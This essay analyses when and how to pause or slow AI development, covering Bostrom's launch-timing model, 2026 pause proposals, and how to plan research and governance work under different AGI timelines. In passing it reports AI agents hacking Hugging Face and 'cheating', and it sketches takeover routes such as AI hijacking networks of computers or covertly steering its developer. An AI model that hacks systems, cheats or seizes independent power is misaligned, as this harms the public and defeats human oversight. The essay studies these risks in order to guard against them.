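Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models couldn't yet act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models much more useful to study, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities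 could greatly reduce the risk. But his argument is mostly about research on models, and a pause in 2023 would also have affected regulation. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act, and a pause would have let the Act take effect when AI was less advanced.

The size of the difference depends on the kind of work. With about 1,100 people working on AI safety, as in 2025, an extra month gives the field about 92 person-years of labour. If AI systems multiplied that labour by ten, an extra month during crunch time would give it more than 900. The two months are worth about the same for serial work, such as passing a law or completing a long chain of research steps. Once people have started, a month of delay gives them one more month to finish, whenever it comes (unless AI speeds up the steps themselves).

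An early month of delay is worth more than a later one when the work has a deadline well before superintelligence, because delay after the deadline comes too late to help. For example, companies need good security before they have a system worth stealing, and rivals have to sign a power-sharing deal before one of them is clearly ahead.

The value of extra time also depends on whether people would use it well. Cotra's plan for redirecting AI labour to safety assumes that companies would use a late delay well, though none had committed to doing so. An early delay could be wasted because too few people see the need for it. Patel used a version of this worry as the headline quotation for his debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

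### Whether delay now uses up delay later

People mostly don't have to choose between slowing dangerous AI now and slowing it later. *Slowing AI* points out that a policy that slows it now would probably make similar policies more likely later. The main exception is a leading company's head start. If a company uses up a three-month lead by being cautious this year, it won't have that lead to use next year.

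Some policies unintentionally shrink the lead that the top AI companies have over their competitors. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size stops only the companies at the front, so the others catch up. Raising the price of computing power slows everyone about equally, and keeping research secrets from spreading mainly slows the companies behind. Someone who wants the leaders to be able to slow down during crunch time should therefore prefer these two policies to the ban.

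A halt might also make later progress faster, because chips and algorithms can keep improving while nobody trains larger models. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes this "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and a government bans larger training runs for two years. When the ban ends, a company can jump straight to a run four times the size. If that run takes six months, the ban has delayed AI of that level by only six months, and nobody has had the chance to learn from the models in between.

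The example assumes that companies keep buying chips they can't fully use, but they might not. Governments could also raise the limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once. Algorithms may be a harder problem than chips during crunch time, when AI systems could make years' worth of discoveries in months. A late pause that stopped large training runs but not research could build up a big overhang very quickly.

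### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should be launched on a person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die of something without superintelligence.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching immediately then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. This is true for any *x* below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

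Those aren't the only two options, though, because waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk if the launch happened today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

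If this comes out negative, it is best to launch at once. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

In the middle row, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. Waiting 2.6 years raises it to about 1,270, even though about 6% of people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. After that, another month would remove about 0.2 percentage points of AI risk, but about 0.2% of people would die during it, so waiting longer gains nothing. The wait is shorter in the top row because safety research reduces the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths during a longer wait, and shorter in the bottom row because the safety work is soon finished.

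Bostrom then adds several complications, which mostly change the wait modestly. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, for example, the wait in the middle row grows by about three weeks. The wait also grows if people care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth, and shrinks if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a two-phase version of his model. Before AGI is available, researchers can study only its predecessors, so safety improves at a moderate rate. Once developers have a system ready to deploy, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios, it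 is best to pause for months or a few years after reaching AGI, and often to reach it sooner than people otherwise would.

He also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule that depends on safety tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong reason to wait. The rule leads to earlier launches when systems keep passing and later ones when they keep failing. It helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

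Bostrom warns that a pause could go badly wrong in practice. If it came too early, it might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Rivals might cheat on a treaty, the enforcement system could become oppressive, or a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban.

He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its own lead to be cautious, because this needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his model. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international one longer still, but both would carry a higher risk of the failures he describes. So he doesn't think the model alone supports any particular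 policy.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's result depends heavily on the person-affecting assumption. If what matters most is whether humanity has a long future, ordinary deaths, however terrible, no longer limit the wait. The main reason not to wait is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Replacing the model's death rate with a yearly extinction risk *h* makes the best launch risk *h*/(*h* + *r*).

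Suppose *h* is 0.1% and AI risk again starts at 20% and halves every year. The best wait rises from 2.6 years to 7.1, and the risk at launch falls from 3.4% to 0.14%. If AI risk falls by only 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 29 years. So for someone who counts future generations, slow progress on safety is a reason to wait much longer, whereas in Bostrom's model it is a reason to go ahead. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from this point of view if they make extinction less likely. He leaves a full treatment for later work.

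However, people who count future generations don't always favour a long wait. If the yearly extinction risk from other causes were 1%, perhaps because people could use existing AI to make new weapons, the best wait in the first case would be 3.8 years. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous the world would be during the delay.

Even if only people now alive count, the best wait differs from person to person. If the risk halves every year, someone who expects to live another 60 years does best with a wait of 3.2 years, while someone with eight years left should want a wait of less than five months. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best wait, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. Many old people would accept a longer wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks younger people's concern for their parents may roughly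 cancel this out.

The advice to hurry towards AGI also depends on a pause being possible afterwards. In the example with a 2.6-year wait, the average risk at launch would rise from 3.4% to 11.7% if there were only an even chance of getting that wait. Anyone who doubts that companies will pause once they have AGI has a good reason not to hurry towards it, even on Bostrom's assumptions about whose interests count.

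### Where safety costs most

Bostrom's model has a single launch, but developers will probably pass through many levels of capability, and some may require much more caution than others. The "safety tax" at each level is how much developers have to invest in safety, relative to capabilities, to stay safe. Slowing down is one way to meet it. If delay is limited, it should be used at the levels where the tax is highest.

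According to one argument, extra time is worth most when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI that is only about as capable as people has few ways to threaten humanity's survival. It would struggle to build an independent base of power, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because such a laboratory needs so much computing power. It might try to steer its developer from within, but the developer controls the hardware and can watch for this.

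Strong superintelligence could do far more damage than moderate superintelligence, but developers might know how to make it safe by the time they could build it. Moderately superintelligent systems would already have worked on alignment theory, and people would have had a lot of practice aligning dangerous systems. Developers would probably also agree more about which methods were too risky, which would make it easier for them to jointly avoid those methods.

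AI's abilities are also likely to be most uneven in the middle of the transition. Before then, automation advances at human speed, so no field gets very far ahead of the rest. In the middle, AI might be superhuman at improving capabilities but not at safety research, because capabilities are easier to measure. Strong superintelligence could do every kind of research, so the balance between fields would depend on how people divided up the computing power.

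On this view, a company with a short lead should save it for the middle period, and governments should prepare for a costly slowdown during that period. Neither can neglect earlier systems, which are the first to pose an appreciable risk and will help align their successors. Before the peak, it would also help to speed up AI tools that make safety research or international agreements easier.

The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is some evidence that the tax rises sooner. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, which he thinks might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a takeover would be far less severe than extinction, but it would give AI systems the independent base of power that, according to the argument, early AGI will lack.

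The tax might also stay high afterwards. Whether it falls depends partly on whether advanced AI reasons well about questions that nobody can test. One sceptic of the argument gave this only a 30–40% chance by default, even if the AI was trying to do what its developers wanted. The middle period could also be short. If AI research ran ten times faster than it does now, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, too little time to set up a slowdown from scratch.

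### Pauses and speed limits proposed in 2026

Many people inside the AI companies want the option to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. The White House accord on superintelligence, which followed in September, was much less cautious. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

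Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would apply at the stage when a delay may be worth most.

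Christiano's call for a pause, published on 16 November, is mainly an argument for acting early. In his interview with Patel, he said companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the technology in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies would find it very hard to slow down, even if they saw their own systems going out of control. A pause now would make a later pause possible. Because it would cover algorithms, it would also avoid half of the overhang problem, though chips would still accumulate.

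In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead wants laws that slow development, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

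Lifland's plan seems better suited to someone who thinks alignment needs many years, and Amodei's to someone who thinks one or two would be enough. The fear that a pause would never end also counts against Lifland's plan. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers an endless pause unlikely, arguing that people won't forget about advanced AI if it would be so useful. Bostrom has a somewhat different worry, that people could remember the benefits and still keep postponing the launch.

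Companies can also slow down alone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else follows, which limits what it loses. He thinks this could be easier than getting companies to promise to pause if others do, because a company that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

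The delays so far have been short. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September). Bostrom recommends this kind of response to testing. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and shelving a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one.

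Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). If each generation otherwise took four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. If AI cut the cycle to one month, the same waits would lengthen it by 47% and 300%. However fast research became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26. The rule therefore has little effect now but would have a large one in an intelligence explosion. But companies could still use older models during the wait or try to make each generation a bigger improvement.

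In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Delays would then come at particular levels of capability instead of on particular dates, which fits the safety-tax argument well if someone can measure those levels.

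OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one such measure. One advantage over limits on training compute is that perplexity also reflects how efficiently algorithms use that compute.

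Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

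Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at a fixed perplexity, publicly available models have improved 52% as fast as the best publicly available models overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. By METR's central estimate, a halving would return Anthropic to roughly its pace before October 2025. The slowdown would be smaller if companies moved their researchers and computing power into the later stages of training, as Kaplan expects.

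## Research and governance compared for early, middle and late arrival

People planning research or legislation cannot count on a slowdown in AI development, and campaigning for one also takes people and money. Anyone deciding what to work on therefore has to compare very different projects without knowing when transformative AI will arrive.

In a made-up example, a team can take on only one of three projects. It can persuade a leading AI company to make a safety commitment, which takes effect almost at once and is worth 1 whenever transformative AI arrives. It can work on a treaty, which is worth 3 if transformative AI is more than six years away and nothing otherwise. Or it can start an alignment theory programme, which is worth 2.5 if transformative AI is more than eight years away and nothing otherwise. The expected value of the treaty or the theory programme is its full value times the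 chance that transformative AI arrives late enough.

| | Early forecast | Middle forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than six years | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of more than eight years | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Value of company commitment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of treaty | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Value of theory programme | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Value of theory programme with a 50% chance that AI makes it redundant | 0.19 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

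The treaty is worth more than the commitment when the chance of having more than six years is above one third. In Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, that chance was 37%, so the treaty was worth 1.11, slightly more than the commitment. He has since moved his forecast earlier, which probably makes the commitment worth more.

The theory programme beats the commitment if the chance of having more than eight years is above 40%. But AI may do the same theoretical work before anyone needs it, and a 50% chance of that doubles the threshold to 80%. The programme is then worth less than the commitment even with the late forecast. Late arrival therefore justifies slow research only if there is also reason to think that AI won't do the work first. The treaty is less exposed to this problem because governments would still have to ratify it even if AI drafted it.

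Someone unsure whether the early or late forecast is right should average the two forecasts' probabilities, weighted by how likely each forecast is to be right, instead of using only the likelier one. With a weight of only 27% on the late forecast, the chance of more than six years is 33.5% (0.73 × 20% + 0.27 × 70%), which is just enough to favour the treaty. So the treaty can be the best choice even for someone who thinks the early forecast is much more likely to be right.

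The choice depends as much on the assumed values as on the dates, so two people with identical forecasts can disagree about what to do. If the treaty were worth 6 instead of 3, it would need about a 17% chance of enough time to match the company commitment, rather than 33%. If it were worth 1.5, it would need 67%. If the treaty were worth 3 but the commitment did three times as much good when AI arrived within six years, the treaty would need 60%. An unfinished treaty might also be worth something, because governments could use the draft and the contacts in an emergency. If it were worth 0.5, the treaty would tie with the commitment even with the early forecast (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1).

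The example has a fast governance project and a slow research project, but it could as easily be the other way round:

| Time before it pays off | Research | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year | Measuring AI progress; investigating incidents; controlling the first automated researchers | Company commitments; executive orders; emergency state laws |
| One to five years | Better methods of oversight; benchmarks that prepare problems for AI researchers | Ordinary laws; draft agreements; trained inspectors |
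| More than five years | Theory with many serial steps; founding a new field | Treaties with inspections; movement building; careers that lead to senior posts |

### A plan for the next 6 to 12 months

Nikola Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues for working almost entirely on projects that pay off within a year. He published the post eight days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, when he thought the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, in many cases people can avoid catastrophe only by pausing AI development, or slowing it sharply, within 6 to 12 months. In those cases, a project's quality doesn't matter unless the project can help bring about the pause or slowdown.

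He recommends three kinds of work for people without technical skills. The first is persuading AI companies to slow down or pause without government involvement. The second is lobbying California for a law or executive order with the same effect. The third is lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack happens within six months. He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that are unlikely to work in time, and that they should probably switch.

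Some of the technical work Jurkovic recommends would make a pause workable. Outside groups would measure AI progress, how far AI research is automated and how companies divide their computing power, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to an agreement. Assessors inside companies would look for misalignment and hidden capabilities, and company staff would give them access and time. He would also keep some people working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

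This plan is appealing partly because so few people are doing the work. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Felix Moses, 2026) cites Jurkovic's estimate that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. If the whole field still has about the 1,100 people counted in 2025, that is roughly one person in 73. Adding 15 people would double the number doing this work, which is true of few other parts of the field.

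California's legislative calendar is a serious obstacle, though. Bills there ordinarily take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, after Jurkovic's deadline. As Moses explains, anything faster needs an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or else a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. The ordinary route can be slow. California has passed a law requiring AI auditors to register with the state, but the register doesn't open until 2029.

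California has moved quickly at times. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to draft recommendations on outside auditors and emergency shutdowns, and the resulting report came out two months later. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the report calls for the state to have the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement and to order shutdowns if a catastrophe is imminent. The day after the report came out, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think legislation of this kind could pass early in 2027.

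A law's contents matter as much as its timing. Moses gives high priority to safety standards that a model must meet before release. A commenter on his post replies that the next few AI systems won't be unsafe, so such standards would barely slow anyone down, and that people need a delay in training instead. A cap on recursive self-improvement would meet this objection if legislators set it low enough to restrict developers, but a shutdown power would do so only if officials were willing to use it before a disaster. Moses also expects some version of the shutdown power to pass without extra help, so lobbying for it would be a poor use of a new lobbyist's time. The federal Department of Justice, which has a task force aimed partly at California's AI laws, may also challenge any binding rule.

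Persuading companies to act alone seems less promising. The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, reports that some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its rivals continue. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. Kelsey Piper, whom they also quote, thinks it is a mistake to give up on legislation, because that leaves only the "terrible plan" of convincing companies to slow down voluntarily. Jurkovic would hold back federal lobbying until something worse happens, though he does not rely on companies alone.

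That seems a mistake if it means doing no federal work beforehand. Drafting a bill and getting to know congressional staff take longer than the short window an incident opens. Hashim thinks the chances of federal legislation within a few months are poor but far from zero, and points to two bills that members of Congress outlined in November. Politicians may also respond to smaller incidents than the one Jurkovic is waiting for. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published in September, lawmakers from several states said that agents' recent hacking and cheating should be "a warning shot to us all".

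Other critics object to the aim of the plan. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. In wolajacy's view, recent progress depends on huge investment that would be hard to restart, and never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. The worry about an AI winter is more convincing for an open-ended halt than for a slowdown with a fixed rule for resuming, during which companies could still sell existing models. The argument also depends on how bad it would be to wait for decades, which is a question of values, not timing.

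Lifland has nearly the opposite concern, that a year's delay is far too short. If he is right, a California law can only give people more time to reach an international deal, so the fast and slow projects depend on each other. Suppose that in the example above, Jurkovic's kind of work has a 20% chance of delaying AI enough to turn the early forecast into the late one. The chance of having more than six years then rises from 20% to 30%, and the value of the treaty rises from 0.6 to 0.9. That extra 0.3 is lost unless someone has already started on the treaty.

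### The case for keeping slow projects

Ord, who once recommended a decade of movement building, now argues for a portfolio that covers both early and late arrival. He wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare much more for early arrival. But he thinks specialists in AI risk may already put too much effort into it and probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. His examples include founding an organisation, training students, doing foundational research and working up to a senior post in government.

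As one example, Ord says he nearly didn't write an earlier book on existential risk because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be enough time, and he has since met many people who work on the largest risks because they read it. He then assumed it was too late to write another, but by March 2026 he had changed his mind, because on his forecast a book that needs five years loses only a fifth of its expected value.

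He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will remain their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because people's best options are often several times better than their second-best. A slow project that is *k* times as good as the quick alternative remains better as long as its chance of finishing in time is above 1/*k*. A project three times as good needs a one-in-three chance, like the treaty.

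The loss of a fifth depends on Ord's forecast, though. Under Kokotajlo's forecast from the same month, which has a median of 2030, the book would have lost more than half its value. Someone who agrees with Jurkovic might put the chance of having five years at only 20%. The book would then have to be five times as good as the quick alternative, and few people could write one that good.

Slow projects can grow very large. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give more to effective charities, and over 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples are weak evidence about the typical slow project, because people remember the successes. But they show why an average lead time can mislead, since one project that grows a thousandfold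 can make up for many that fail.

Jurkovic's plan itself depends on slow work that others did earlier. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sneha Revanur describes her work at Encode, an advocacy group she founded at 15. About six years later, it had helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York and defeat an attempt to override state laws. Moses names it as one of the main groups behind California's frontier AI laws. Lobbyists generally need several years to build relationships with legislators, so people who switch to California now will probably get more done by joining a group like Encode than by starting their own.

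Critics commenting on Ord's essay disagree about what the field is neglecting. One thinks most people should still focus on early arrival, partly because people plan more practically for the near future. Another says the field isn't well prepared for early arrival, because it does too much alignment research and too little to delay AI. This commenter adds that reports on problems other than alignment almost never discuss how to solve them if AI comes soon. It is fair to judge governance research in particular by whether it addresses this, since a report on AI's legal status that needs ten years of debate is in effect a plan for late arrival.

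Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, says people working on existential risk put far too much into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years, while Jurkovic says most nontechnical people are working on plans that are too slow. They could both be right, because a project that pays off in three years is too slow for Jurkovic's deadline and may still be no help with a problem that takes decades. Nobody seems to have measured how the field divides its effort among plans for different arrival dates, so claims about the current balance are mostly impressions.

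The balance between research and advocacy may be a bigger problem than the balance between preparing for early, middle and late arrival. One writer estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and thinks this is backwards because people already understand fairly well why AI companies have bad incentives, while getting governments to change those incentives is harder. If so, moving some researchers into advocacy could help whenever transformative AI arrives. But advocates also need specific proposals, and the disagreement about what a California law should contain shows that some aren't ready.

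A different objection to Ord's portfolio is that people can do the urgent work first and start slow projects later if AI hasn't arrived. The example can test this. Suppose the team can now do both the commitment and the treaty but has to start one of them a year after the other. Whichever comes second loses some of its value:

| | Chance that AI arrives in the first year | Chance of more than seven years | Commitment first | Treaty first |
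|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 30% | 17.5% | 1 + 0.53 = 1.53 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Late forecast | 3% | 65% | 1 + 1.95 = 2.95 | 2.1 + 0.97 = 3.07 |

With the early forecast, the urgent work should clearly come first. With the late forecast, starting the treaty first is slightly better, because the commitment will almost certainly still be possible a year later. The case for starting slow work immediately is stronger for projects whose growth compounds, such as a movement, because if they start a year late they lose their last and largest year of growth.

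A field doesn't have to choose an order, because different people can work on both at once. If every doubling of effort on a project adds a benefit in proportion to the project's value in the first table, the field should divide its effort in the same proportions. With the lower values for theory, the early forecast gives 56% to commitments, 34% to treaties and 10% to theory. The late forecast gives 26%, 55% and 19%. So even a field that accepted the early forecast would keep 44% of its effort on slow projects, and Jurkovic's advice that most people should switch is compatible with a fairly mixed portfolio. The calculation assumes that small efforts are useful. If a treaty team of three people would achieve nothing, as is possible, the field should either fund the work well enough to be useful or leave it out.

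### What each plan loses if the date is wrong

In the example, a team that works on the treaty loses 1 if AI arrives in year 3, because it could have had the commitment instead. A team that works on the commitment loses 2 if AI arrives in year 20, because it could have had a treaty worth 3. The second loss is twice the first, so the treaty needs only a one-in-three chance of enough time to be as good a choice as the commitment.

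If people follow Jurkovic's plan and transformative AI arrives in 2040, they will have abandoned slow projects that may be hard to restart. Although a researcher can return to a half-finished book, an organisation that has lost its staff may never recover. People who warned of a catastrophe by 2028 will also find it harder to persuade others to listen. The plan will still have produced better ways of measuring AI progress, assessors with experience inside AI companies and perhaps a California law that legislators can improve. A late arrival therefore harms the campaign for an immediate pause the most and the technical groundwork the least.

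If people plan for late arrival and transformative AI arrives in 2028, their books will not yet be published and their students will not have graduated. The larger loss is that experienced people will have worked on something else during the last year in which they had influence. People who already have contacts in companies or legislatures therefore have a reason to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify.

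Jurkovic's own forecasts have changed quickly. In an earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, his median for AGI was 2027. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and AI had affected the world less than he expected. By 17 November, after METR's assessment, it was back to about the end of 2027. Someone who started a three-year project in February based on his median would have expected to finish ten months before AGI. Under the November median, the same project would finish more than a year after AGI. A person who changed jobs each time the median moved would have finished very little, so a good plan has to work even if the date shifts by a couple of years in either direction.

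One way to do that is to plan for an unusually early date. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) argues that when extinction is at stake, the deadline should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not the median. In January Colbourn thought that date was the end of 2026, and he wanted a global treaty banning superintelligence by then. This is a good argument for starting early, but not for dropping every project that will miss the deadline. Even with the late forecast in the example, the 10% date comes within six years, so a strict deadline would rule out the example's treaty, even though it would have a 70% chance of being ready before AGI arrives and be worth twice as much as the commitment. Colbourn's proposed treaty would also have missed his deadline if it had taken seven years, as the Montreal Protocol did.

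Another way is to decide in advance when to reconsider. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (June 2025) proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in mid-2025. Valentine worries that AGI could seem imminent every year, so that the sense of emergency keeps rising without ever leading to anything. A review date would limit what people lose by following an early forecast that turns out to be wrong.

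"Feels much the same" is too vague to settle an argument, as Valentine more or less admits. A better test would be something that early and late forecasts disagree about, such as whether Anthropic's capability index starts rising faster during 2027. Someone who leaves a doctorate to lobby in California could ask for a year's leave and use that evidence to help decide whether to return. People on slow projects should also know in advance what evidence would make them stop.

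### Why people with the same forecast should do different work

The values in the example are for an average team, and individuals' effectiveness varies much more than the forecasts do. Suppose an engineer at a leading AI company is twice as effective as the average team at winning a company commitment, but half as effective at working on a treaty. Under the early forecast, her work would be worth 2 on the commitment and 0.3 on the treaty. A diplomat who is a fifth as effective as the average team with companies and average on treaties would contribute 0.2 and 0.6. Even though they share the same forecast, she should work on the commitment and he should work on the treaty. The treaty remains his better option as long as the chance of having more than six years is above 7% (0.2/3).

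Company employees can also do things that outsiders can't, such as asking for more computing power for safety research, giving assessors proper access and raising the question of a pause with people who have to listen to them. Those opportunities may end when AI takes over their jobs, so they have a strong reason to concentrate on early arrival even if they think it unlikely. Elected officials and their advisers are in a similar position while they hold office.

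Most students have little influence to use before 2028. Suppose a student could add 0.1 by leaving university to campaign now, or 2 by finishing her training, but only gets the 2 if AI is more than six years away. Even under the early forecast, finishing has an expected value of 0.4. One commenter on Ord's essay similarly argues that a student can sacrifice her career only once, so she should wait until doing so would make a difference. Revanur's success with Encode shows that this doesn't apply to every student. A student who already has an unusual opportunity should judge it on its merits, as an older person would.

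Late and early arrival also call for different working habits. Ord thinks that people who take late arrival seriously should spend less time on the daily AI news and be less willing to compromise their values to please the people now in charge. They should also avoid statements that will discredit them if transformative AI comes late. A lobbyist trying to pass an emergency law in California has to follow the news closely, deal with whoever is in office and say plainly that the danger is near. One person would struggle to do both kinds of work well, so the field needs specialists in each.

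Money is easier to divide than a career. Like the field as a whole, a large funder should support several kinds of project, because the tenth grant for one purpose usually does less good than the first. A small donor doesn't have enough money to exhaust the best opportunity and should usually fund just one. Funders can also pay for slow projects in stages. If a funder spreads a treaty programme's budget evenly over six years and transformative AI arrives after three, half the money is still available for an emergency. But a charity can't hire good people on the promise of a few months' pay, so each stage has to last long enough for the staff to do serious work.

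The source of funding also affects how it can be used. Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement calling on people to reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company, says numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign. According to Hashim and colleagues, he said they feared losing relationships or future funding. Donors with no ties to AI companies can therefore do the most good by paying for work those companies may dislike, such as campaigns for a pause or critical investigations. Anthropic's employees will soon have far more to give, but groups that depend on their donations may find it harder to press Anthropic to slow down.
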